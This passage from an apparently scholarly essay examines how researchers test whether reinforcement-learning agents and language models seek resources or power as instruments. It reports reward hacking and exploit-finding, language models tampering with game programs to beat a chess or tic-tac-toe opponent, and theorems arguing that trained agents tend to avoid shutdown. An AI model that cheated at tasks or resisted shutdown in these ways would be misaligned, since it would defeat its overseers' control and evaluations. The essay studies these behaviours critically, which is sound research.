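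The drug-patent setting is an example. US law delays approval of a cheaper generic drug for 30 months in certain patent disputes, and companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row. The first patch closed that loophole. The next ones limited the delays a company could obtain by settling with a generic manufacturer, and later ones addressed repeated lawsuits and moving patients to a slightly altered product. All of these tactics keep competitors out for longer, so the sequence resembles redirection, with time free of competition as the resource instead of ore.

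The resemblance is imperfect, because the training reward encouraged the model to move on. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing, and a plan that beat the record earned a bonus. A model trained with this reward would probably keep searching even if it had learned nothing about why delays were useful. The results also depend on a simulator and on language models as judges. But Liu and colleagues checked the judge that matched exploits to real amendments against human labels, and the two agreed in 93 of 100 cases.

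If a designer moves the three lagoon targets in CoastRunners but doesn't change the scoring, the boat may well find another place to circle. A researcher could mistake this for a persistent interest in targets, when it would only show that the patch had left the faulty reward in place.

### Who does the redirecting?

The most serious objection to retraining tests is that they may reveal what training can find rather than the earlier policy's goal. Training searches for policies that earn more reward, so when a patch lowers the current policy's reward, it moves to a different one. The new policy may gather the same resource from a new source because that now earns the most reward, even if the old policy was a crude routine unconnected to the resource's later use.

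The mining game from the previous section illustrates the problem. Once the duplication bug is gone, the farmer and the agent whose only goal was to win both do best by mining three ore and paying. With enough further training, both would do that. Their behaviour might differ immediately after the patch, but their final behaviour would not show what they had been doing before it.

The hide-and-seek results partly support the objection, because a seeker that understood ramps as one of several ways over a wall might have found a substitute in far fewer than 270 million episodes. But box surfing is an odd trick that takes several exact steps, so its slow discovery doesn't prove that the seekers lacked this understanding. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared their training method with one that showed the model the same kind of growing list of patches but never changed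 its weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. With training, the model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that regulators had historically closed, compared with 42.81 percent without it. The untrained model's plans also stayed close to what it had written at the start. Much of the movement into new loopholes therefore came from the weight updates, although the untrained model was clearly capable of some.

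One reply is that adapting to changed consequences is what makes something an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its causal diagrams represent both the quantities in a situation and the rules connecting them, so researchers can check whether a decision rule changes when they alter the decision's effects. A patch is one such alteration. If digging at a certain seam used to yield two ore and now yields one, the test is whether the digging changes. On this definition, a change of policy after retraining is some evidence that the system is an agent.

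But the definition also requires researchers to say which system adapted. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat behaves the same way after the rewiring, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a policy usually changes only if someone trains it again. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not.

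The definition therefore supports using retraining tests, but it also supports most of the objection to them. Developers who plan to keep patching and training a system need to know what behavior the whole process will produce next, and a retraining test measures that directly. To find out what a finished network will do when its usual source of ore disappears, they need a frozen test, which leaves the weights as they were before the patch.

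The speed of redirection could still be evidence about the earlier policy. Researchers could patch the game, continue training the old network, and train a fresh one for comparison. If the old network turned to the new source much sooner, it presumably retained something from its earlier training, though perhaps only skill at moving around. Even such skills carried over unevenly in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues took agents that had learned to play, replaced the last layer of their networks, and trained them on five new tasks. The agents did slightly better on three of these than both fresh networks and agents pretrained to explore. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than fresh networks did, although they had built shelters throughout the original game.

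## Fixing an exploit while the agent stays unchanged

In a frozen test, the agent plays the patched game with its old weights. If it leaves a sealed seam of ore and walks to another, it must be using something it had already learned, so the objection to retraining tests does not apply.

Frozen tests suit bugs better than loopholes, because most game-playing networks take in the screen but not the reward, which only the training algorithm uses. If OpenAI had stopped giving points for the lagoon targets in CoastRunners but left the targets in place, a frozen agent would have kept circling unless it could read the score on the screen. Repairing a bug, however, changes what happens in the game, so the agent has some chance of observing the difference.

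### When an easier game defeats the agent

An agent that does nothing useful after a patch may never have had the aim in question, or it may have the aim but fail because the scene is unfamiliar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, where it no longer does anything sensible. A capability failure is poor evidence about the agent's aim, because an agent with the right aim could fail in the same way.

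Experiments on Atari games suggest that capability failures are very common, even when the change makes the game easier. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball, which should help the player. Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, averaged 16.0 points in the original game and −12.6 in the easier version without retraining. Agents trained on the easier version averaged 18.1, so the game was still winnable. The original agents had learned to predict the ball's path from the opponent's paddle, and the change removed that clue.

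A later and larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), tested agents from several training methods on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The agents had trained only on the original games. For comparison, more than 120 people each practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15. The table shows some of the average scores, including those of IMPALA, a method that used a more complex network.

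| Game and change | PPO agents | IMPALA agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars parked | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player's figure coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
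| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

Raw scores can mislead, because a variation may also change what random play earns. The study therefore subtracts the random score from each result before comparing them:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

Random play in Pong scores about −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agents beat that by 38.6 points in the original and by 5.6 in the variation, so their margin fell by about 85 percent. IMPALA's margin fell by only about 10 percent. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard methods and stayed above expert human level on average across the variations, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison.

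People improved on 13 of those 15 games. This supports the claim that the variations were not harder, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. Unlike a frozen agent, the human players could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, and they had already practised the original.

Kangaroo comes closest to the patch we are interested in. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, and she earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents prioritize killing enemies over the rescue. Removing the monkeys eliminates one source of points but leaves a safe route to the others. The PPO agents then scored zero, so they did not collect any fruit.

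These agents may have scored zero because they had never learned to reach the joey, rather than because monkeys were their only goal. In the 2024 experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained from scratch on a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts also scored zero. The researchers attribute this to the agents never reaching the joey in training and so never receiving the reward for it. If an agent hasn't learned how to reach the alternative, its failure to go there doesn't show whether it would pursue it if it could.

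### Controls for an unfamiliar scene

One remedy is a sham change, which alters the scene as much as the patch does but leaves the exploit open. Suppose the designers of the mining game seal a seam with a grey slab. In the sham version, they put an identical slab on the bare rock beside the seam. If the agent plays badly in both versions, the slab is the cause. If it digs normally in the sham version and changes its behaviour only when the seam is sealed, the closure probably mattered.

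Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of matching in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They recoloured the bricks in one test and the score display and upper wall in another, so that both changes affected a similar number of pixels. They were comparing how robust different training methods were, but the same design would work for a patch.

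A good sham change should affect the same objects as the patch, not just the same number of pixels. In the 2025 Atari study, the PPO agents scored 413 when every Breakout brick was coloured red, slightly above the original 391. Colouring only the paddle and ball red cut the score to 4, although they take up far less of the screen. In the mine, the sham change could recolour the seam while it continues to yield ore.

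The designers could also stop the seam from yielding ore without changing how it looks, so the agent would see nothing unfamiliar when it arrives. But many Atari agents see only the last four frames of the game. If nothing on the screen shows that the digging has failed, such an agent gets the same input as before and will keep digging, whatever its aim. This patch works as a test only if the agent can observe the result, for instance through a count of the ore it holds.

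Researchers also need to show that the agent can use the alternative source. They could start the frozen agent beside the second seam, with the first out of reach, and see whether it digs. The second seam may also need to look like the first. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. An agent that learned to mine yellow ore might similarly ignore a red seam that is just as useful.

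HackAtari is of limited use for building such alternatives because it can change only what the console's memory exposes, and it mostly removes things. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as new, editable programs. Researchers can now move the ladders in Kangaroo, turn bonuses into penalties or change the scoring, so they could close one source of a resource and add another. In the first tests, frozen PPO agents again mostly did worse on modified versions of 15 games than on the originals, so a source-level patch will need the same controls.

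Training on varied levels makes the patched scene less unfamiliar to the agent, but the levels have to vary in the right way. Langosco and colleagues used games that generate a new layout for every level, and their agents still learned the wrong goals because the rewarded object was always in the same place. In CoinRun, where agents run and jump towards a coin, moving the coin to a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made them go for it much more often.

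Varied training can also spoil the test. If the training levels include a sealed seam with an open one nearby, the agent earns reward for switching to the open one, so switching in the frozen test would only show what it learned in training. It would be safer to put slabs in some training levels and second seams in others, with no level where a slab closes a seam the agent was using.

### Testing whether an agent understands tunnels

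An earlier project shows how several frozen tests can check one another. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Atari games so that a researcher can stop play at any point, edit the state and let the agent continue. They used Breakout to examine a popular claim about what agents learn. DeepMind researchers had suggested that a strong agent was learning to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which is the best way to score because the ball gets trapped above the wall and knocks out many bricks quickly. If so, digging the tunnel is a small example of an instrumental strategy, since most of its value comes from what happens afterwards.

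Foley and colleagues turned this and two simpler ideas into requirements that an agent should meet:

- It can quickly remove any single remaining brick.
- It can return the ball whatever angle the ball starts at.
- It quickly opens and uses a tunnel wherever one is nearly finished.

The experiment used two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. In the normal game, they averaged 407 and 777 points, respectively, out of a possible 864. Each test condition had 30 trials, and in each trial the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

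Both agents coped well with new starting angles. The longer-trained one cleared a whole level at least once from every angle except the horizontal, where the ball bounces from side to side forever. Single bricks were harder to remove. The median time ranged from about 20 to 400 steps depending on the brick's position, with no obvious pattern. For the third requirement, the researchers gave the agents boards with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick. The agents mostly ignored where the tunnel was. The shorter-trained agent kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen, and the longer-trained one kept sending it to the centre column.

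Foley and colleagues reject the idea that these agents seek out tunnels. The test of starting angles supports this, because it shows that an edited game didn't simply make the agents play badly overall. But the single-brick test suggests another explanation, because an agent that can't aim at a chosen brick can't finish a tunnel in a chosen place, even if it has learned how useful tunnels are. The results show that the agents' own tunnels came from a habit of hitting the ball to one place, but not whether an agent with better aim would have used the available tunnels.

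### Moving right or moving to the wall

The CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem because the agent remained skilful throughout. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent, without further training, generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before.

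This ruled out the coin as the agent's goal but left at least two other possibilities. The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall, and in an ordinary level both would take it to the end wall. So the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

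The result is convincing because the two explanations made opposite predictions about something the agent could clearly do. It also shows that different parts of one system can point to different goals. PPO trains the policy alongside a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have concluded that it was the wall, which doesn't match what the agent did.

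The permeable wall does not show whether "move right" is a goal or a fixed habit. A policy that pressed right by default and jumped when something was in the way would also have passed through every time. To tell these apart, researchers could build levels where the agent must go left before it can get further right.

### Comparing a goal with a script

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to put a number on this kind of question. They compare two explanations of an observed path. On one, the system is an agent that picks good actions for reaching some goal. On the other, it is a device, which follows a fixed table that links what is in front of it and its last move to its next move. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

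P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all goals on a list, and M_d is their probability averaged over all possible tables. Both explanations allow the agent to make mistakes. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system walks ten steps along a corridor to a dead end, with four possible moves at each step and only empty floor in view. If the dead end is its goal, each step has one best action, and the averaging gives the ten correct steps a probability of 1/11. If the list has four goals and the other three don't fit, M_g is 1/44, or about 0.023. The average over tables gives a probability of about 0.0035 for making the same move all ten times in the same situation. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

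Langosco and colleagues applied the method to paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
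| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path is goal misgeneralization and the third is a capability failure, so the calculation separates the two cases that are easiest to confuse after a patch. But the examples were very clean. The researchers generated the paths with simple rules, such as "take the shortest path to the old place" or "move at random for up to 50 steps", rather than with a trained network. They also warn that choosing a sensible list of goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large games.

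The result depends heavily on the list of goals. If the corridor example has 400 possible goals instead of 4, M_g shrinks by a factor of about 100, and the probability that the same walk came from an agent drops from about 0.87 to about 0.06. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes this objection. It argues that any system with inputs and outputs fits some goal, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, so whether we call a system goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer, and they describe an ordinary thermostat as a borderline case because the two explanations are about equally simple. "Move right" in CoinRun may be a borderline case too.

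A researcher can still use the method in the mining game by fixing the lists of goals and tables before the test. The goals might be each open seam and the vault, and the tables might cover every simple rule based on what is directly ahead. If the frozen agent takes short routes to the second seam from many starting points, the goal-seeking explanation should fit its behavior much better. This would be evidence against a fixed habit, but it wouldn't show whether the agent sought the ore as a means or an end.

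### Language models and the price of playing fair

Language models that play games allow a different kind of frozen test, because researchers can explain a new rule to them in words. In a preliminary report from a two-week research sprint, Gerson and Aditya kept an exploit open and varied the drawbacks of the honest alternative. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to beat a strong computer opponent at a game, and gave them a command line that also let them tamper with the game.

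The two games were chess and tic-tac-toe on a 6 × 6 board, with four in a row needed to win. In tic-tac-toe, a win was worth 10 points and a draw or a loss −1. The model could ask for a hint that gave it the best move, but doing so carried a penalty. The researchers varied the penalty between sets of runs, with 20 runs at each level. They stopped a run once the model took a hint, and classed each run by whether the model took a hint or tried to cheat first.

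Models might differ in how often they cheat only because some miss the exploit or underestimate the opponent. To reduce these differences, each model's instructions were to study the game's program first and to play a practice game, which it would normally lose.

All three models mostly took hints when the point deduction was small, and they cheated more as it grew, in a roughly linear trend. When a hint deducted 11 points, winning with one hint gave a score of −1, the same as losing, and the models almost never took one. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most and GPT-5 least in both games. Three weaker models (o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS) often took hints even at 11 points, so their choices provide little evidence about whether they weighed the deduction.

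This design largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar scenes, since only one number in the instructions changes between conditions. The results are also strong evidence against a fixed habit of cheating, because the strong models switched between cheating and hints according to the price, as they should if both were means to a win.

However, the models did not act only to maximize points. A win by cheating is worth 10 and a win with a 3-point hint is worth 7, so a pure point maximizer that knew how to cheat would never use a hint. Gerson and Aditya suggest that the models may be balancing points with a bias against cheating, but they did not establish this. The goal of scoring points also came from the instructions, so the experiment shows how the models pursue a goal they are given, not which goals they acquired in training.

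When the researchers removed the hint option, each model cheated either almost never or almost always. A test without this honest alternative would have missed the gradual trade-off. The equivalent in the mining game would be to leave the bug in place and vary how long it takes to walk to an ordinary seam.

The closest results on later models come from machine-learning tasks, not games. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in such tasks and tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 42.9 percent of runs, the model did not take the shortcut. The same model sometimes took it and sometimes did not on tasks with the same structure, so comparing one run before a patch with one run after it would show very little. In most of the runs where they took the shortcut, six of the seven models showed that they recognized what they were doing.

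A frozen language model can change its behavior within an episode much more than a frozen Atari network can. Its input includes everything it has read and done so far in the episode, so it can try one route, see it fail and choose another. Gerson and Aditya found that models that lost the practice game both cheated more and took more hints than models that won it. Merely telling o3 that it had lost made little difference, while telling GPT-5 had a weaker effect than an actual loss. In a few runs that the researchers replayed from different points, o3 also became more likely to cheat after trying and failing to read the opponent's code, although the attempt gave it no useful information.

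If a language model switches to another source of ore within an episode, the network must already have had the ability to switch before the patch. But that ability may be a general skill at getting around obstacles, which the model would apply to any task, rather than something it learned about ore.

A language model's pretraining adds a further complication, because the text it learns from before any training on games may describe the game, its known bugs and how earlier players and AI agents cheated at it. If researchers patch one bug and the model goes straight to another, it may have worked out that the second would serve the same purpose, or it may just be recalling another known exploit. Gerson and Aditya dealt with a related problem in their chess game, which they adapted from an earlier demonstration of a model cheating against Stockfish. They hid the engine's code because a model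 that recognized Stockfish would already know how strong the engine was. For a test of redirection, it would be better to invent a new game with new bugs and to ask the model before play which exploits it already knows.

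## Why gathering should persist when the reward changes

Instead of patching the game, researchers can leave it as it is and change what earns reward. In the mining game, they could stop rewarding the player for breaking into the vault and instead reward lighting a beacon, building a bridge or killing a cave monster. If each of these takes a steel tool, an agent learning any of them has a reason to dig ore. An agent that dug because each lump earned a point loses that reason once lumps earn nothing. So if an agent keeps gathering through many changes of reward, the gathering is probably a means to something, but if it stops when one particular reward is removed, the agent was probably gathering to earn that reward.

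Most game-playing networks don't receive their reward as an input, so researchers normally have to train a separate agent on each reward function and compare the results. This comparison mainly tests which resources are worth learning to gather in a given game, and only indirectly tests the goals of any one trained network.

Even a useful resource isn't useful for everything, so we need some idea of how often gathering should persist.

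### One open room and two locked ones

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with three rooms. One is open, and the other two are behind a door that needs a key. The agent can enter one room and stay there for the rest of the game, collecting that room's reward at every step. The hallway and the key earn nothing. A researcher draws each room's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each room has the same chance of being the best, so the best room is locked two times in three. Without the key, the agent has to take the open room, which is worth 0.5 a step on average. With the key, it can take the best of the three, which is worth 0.75 a step on average, because the expected highest of *n* such draws is *n*/(*n* + 1).

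If the researcher draws many sets of rewards and trains an agent well on each, about two thirds of the agents should fetch a nearby key, and the rest should walk straight into the open room. If an agent fetched the key under every reward function, its behavior would need another explanation, such as gathering for its own sake.

The share of reward functions that make the key worth fetching falls if the key is out of the way. When fetching it takes *k* extra steps, the trip is worthwhile only if the better locked room, discounted by γ^*k*, still beats the open one, which has probability (2/3)γ^*k*. With γ = 0.99, this probability is about 0.60 for a detour of 10 steps and below one half at 29 steps or more, even though the key opens the same doors.

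### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of calculation into a general measure. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The terms are as follows:

- R is a reward function, which here assigns a reward to each state. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and someone has to choose that distribution.
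- V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, written V(s) earlier.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer do anything about it.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into a reward per step. A reward of 1 on every future step adds up to γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1 again. Without this factor, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

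In the hallway, an agent with the key collects the best room's reward from the next step onwards, so V\* − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. This multiplier cancels in the formula for POWER, leaving the average best reward, 0.75. For an agent that has no key and can't get one, POWER is 0.5. Both values hold for every discount factor.

An action can increase POWER without being optimal under most reward functions. If two rooms are open and one is locked, the key raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, but the locked room is the best one only a third of the time, so fetching the key wastes time under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a small example that has exactly these figures. POWER is an average, so a large gain under a few reward functions can raise it even if the action gains nothing under most of them. To predict how many agents will gather a resource, a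 researcher therefore has to calculate how often gathering is optimal, as well as how much POWER it gives.

### Why most reward functions favour more options

POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only for being dead, then being dead has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore used the symmetries of the environment to get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

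Three different rewards, say 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. Whatever the numbers are, the highest reward goes to the open room in two of these and to a locked room in the other four. In general, if one set of options contains a copy of another, then for every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping some of the rewards gives one that favours the larger set. So among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour the larger set.

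The theorems assume an optimal policy and a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. They also count every rearrangement of the reward equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

Discounting matters too. One of their theorems holds for every discount factor, but only if paths through the smaller set of options match paths through the larger one step for step. It doesn't cover the hallway, because fetching a key takes extra steps. Another theorem covers the hallway by considering agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, where a delay doesn't lower the average. It also covers Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player. For most reward functions on Pac-Man's states, an agent maximizes its average reward by avoiding immediate death, because a dead player stays in one final state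 and a living one can still reach thousands of others.

Real training runs usually do discount, and in the hallway a 29-step detour was enough to reverse the majority.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents play perfectly. It covers any procedure that chooses between outcomes based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

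They also prove a stronger version. If *n* different rearrangements work and never lead to the same new setting twice, then settings that favour the second set outnumber the others by at least *n* to 1. In the hallway, the researcher can swap the open room's reward with that of either locked room, so *n* = 2, which matches the two-thirds share.

Even a crude procedure can be retargetable. For example, a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only on a 1 keeps him alive for five settings out of six. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the setting has no effect on it. Gathering that persists under all rewards could likewise be a fixed habit, instead of a sign that gathering is useful.

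The result also depends on which rewards the researcher rearranges. Suppose an agent has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the reward is for the action itself, four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down, so the agent usually dies. If the reward is for where the agent ends up, most settings favour climbing down. Similarly, a researcher would learn little about whether ore is useful by varying the reward for swinging a pick and not the reward for what the ore makes possible.

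Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to Montezuma's Revenge, asking whether trained agents will tend to leave the first room. This part of their paper is a semi-formal argument, and they did not train agents to check it. They imagine a reward paid at the end of the episode for each item the agent then holds, with separate values for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The outcome depends on how well the training method explores:

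- DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, doesn't learn to leave the first room at all. No choice of item values can change that, so it is not retargetable here.
- A method that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If it trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then sends the agent out for the sword.
- Go-Explore, a method designed for thorough exploration, can probably reach many more combinations of items and should be more retargetable still.

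The second case applies to imperfect agents. A perfect agent would leave whenever both items had positive value, because it could end up with both a key and a sword, which together are worth more than either alone.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the key opens the way out of the first room, so an agent rewarded only for swords would still have to fetch it. That makes the game a good test of gathering, but a DQN agent would probably not learn to fetch the key, because it wouldn't find a sword. Gathering that disappears when the reward changes is therefore evidence of bug farming only if the training method lets the agent discover what the resource is for.

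Turner and colleagues had made a related point with a version of POWER that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Someone holding a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. In the hallway, an agent that has never learned that keys open doors has a POWER of 0.5 whether or not it has a key.

### Goals that fit the training

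Both sets of theorems count over reward functions, but a trained agent may not pursue the reward function it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns some goal, represented as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. The reward functions that meet this condition form the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, the set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

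The agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't get back to any state it visited in training. Training didn't depend on the rewards for these new states, so the training-compatible goals can assign them any values. Suppose there are *n* states the agent can keep returning to, and it discounts the future very little. For any goal that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those *n* states gives a goal that favours carrying on. The swap doesn't affect training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when *n* is nine.

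The result concerns shutdown, but a similar argument could apply to collecting a key. If a frozen agent is in a new level with many unfamiliar rooms behind a locked door and only one outside it, most of the goals that fit its training would favour opening the door. This argument assumes that the agent has a goal, not just a fixed habit, and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. Critics have focused on the second assumption.

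### Whether goals are random draws

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training does constrain what agents do in new situations. If you came across an unattended albino snake for the first time, you could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. The number of bad options hardly lowers the chance that you would walk away, because experience with other animals and other people's property has taught you what to do. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so an agent that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

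In his other 2026 paper, on instrumental convergence, Thorstad objects more broadly to counting rearrangements. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if those values were shuffled. He allows that shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, but he doubts that this is true of intelligent agents with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

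The defenders had anticipated part of this. Krakovna and Kramar counted only goals that fit the training because they recognized that training shapes goals. They list the even draw among those goals as a simplifying assumption and call for work on whether it holds. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither reply shows that the draw is even, and Thorstad seems right that it generally isn't. The CoinRun agent, for instance, generally ran past the coin, although getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fitted its training.

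That agent does not give Thorstad much support either, since it applied the wrong lesson in the new levels. His evidence about general learning also comes largely from language models, whereas many of the Atari agents described earlier failed when colours changed.

The objection is weaker against an experiment in which researchers vary the reward themselves. If they draw the room rewards at random and train a new agent on each set, the even draw is part of the design, so they can compare the share of agents that fetch the key with the predicted two thirds. The objection applies again if they extend the result to an agent that somebody else trained for a particular purpose, because that agent's reward was not drawn at random and its learned goal may differ from its reward.

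### From open options to a stock of resources

A further objection is that keeping options open is not the same as accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues proved results about options and survival, but only conjectured that, with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for this conjecture, and that taking everything from others may close off options that depend on them.

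In the hallway, one key raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.75, but a second key opens nothing new and leaves it at 0.75. Spending a resource can reduce POWER, because forty lumps of ore used to make a pick can't also go into a bridge. An agent whose reward requires the pick should still spend them. The theory therefore gives an agent a reason to gather a resource only while more of it would open new options.

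Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* provides a more direct link to resources. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. He then distinguishes several ways in which one position can be more powerful than another. Two of them are enough to separate different kinds of resource:

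- Inclusion. The more powerful position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. A free key is an example. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose this position than the other, but it isn't certain to, because its favourite room may already be open.
- Interiority. The more powerful position extends the available lotteries in every direction. Suppose a suit of armour raises the agent's chance of reaching whichever room it heads for from 60 to 90 percent, and that failure lands it in a random room. The armour then helps with every goal that prefers some rooms to others, so an agent that maximizes expected value will take it if it is free.

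Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may be like the armour, though he warns that this idealizes them considerably. In an experiment, agents should fetch a key under some reward functions and ignore it under others, but they should pick up armour that is easy to get under nearly all of them.

He also proves versions of both relations that allow outcomes to be swapped, much as Turner and colleagues rearrange rewards. These versions can compare positions that lead to entirely different rooms, but they support weaker predictions. Even under the stricter version, a random agent is more likely to choose the powerful position but not certain to, because its favourite outcomes may all follow from the other position.

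### Counting the options

Thorstad raises another difficulty with counting states. He imagines replacing the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents really would enter, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would treat all of Dreamland as much the same thing. In the second case, it is hard to see why counting states should tell us anything about shutdown.

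The same thing can happen in the hallway. If the researcher leaves the key and the door unchanged but divides the open room into ten alcoves and draws a separate reward for each, the agent can end up in twelve places, only two of which are locked. The chance that the best place is locked falls from two in three to one in six.

Rewarding a short list of features, as Turner and Tadepalli do with the items in Montezuma's Revenge, avoids some of this arbitrariness. Ten alcoves with the same contents would then earn the same reward. But someone still has to choose the features, and a different list could change which behavior most reward functions favor. Researchers should therefore fix the list before training and report how often gathering is optimal under it. Otherwise, they could make almost any resource look useful by adding goals that need it.

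### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that researchers can't always predict which of two resources agents will prefer without knowing more about the agents' goals. The proof works for three or more outcomes, but it is easiest to follow with ten rooms. A shield lets the agent rule out one room, and it then lands in one of the other nine at random. A compass lets the agent favour one room, which it reaches with probability 3/12, and it reaches each of the other nine with probability 1/12.

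| Agent's rewards | Expected reward with the shield | Expected reward with the compass |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rooms worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One room worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent for which only one room is bad takes the shield to avoid that room, while an agent for which only one room is good takes the compass to reach it. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents of each kind there are, even if no room is more likely than another to be good. No ranking of the two resources by power could therefore predict the more common choice for every mix of agents.

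This result also applies to POWER, because the number it gives each state depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. Changing the mix of agents in the table changes which resource has more POWER. In an experiment, the researchers choose the mix and can calculate which resource has more. But if agents preferred shields under one set of rewards, that wouldn't show that shields are more useful in general.

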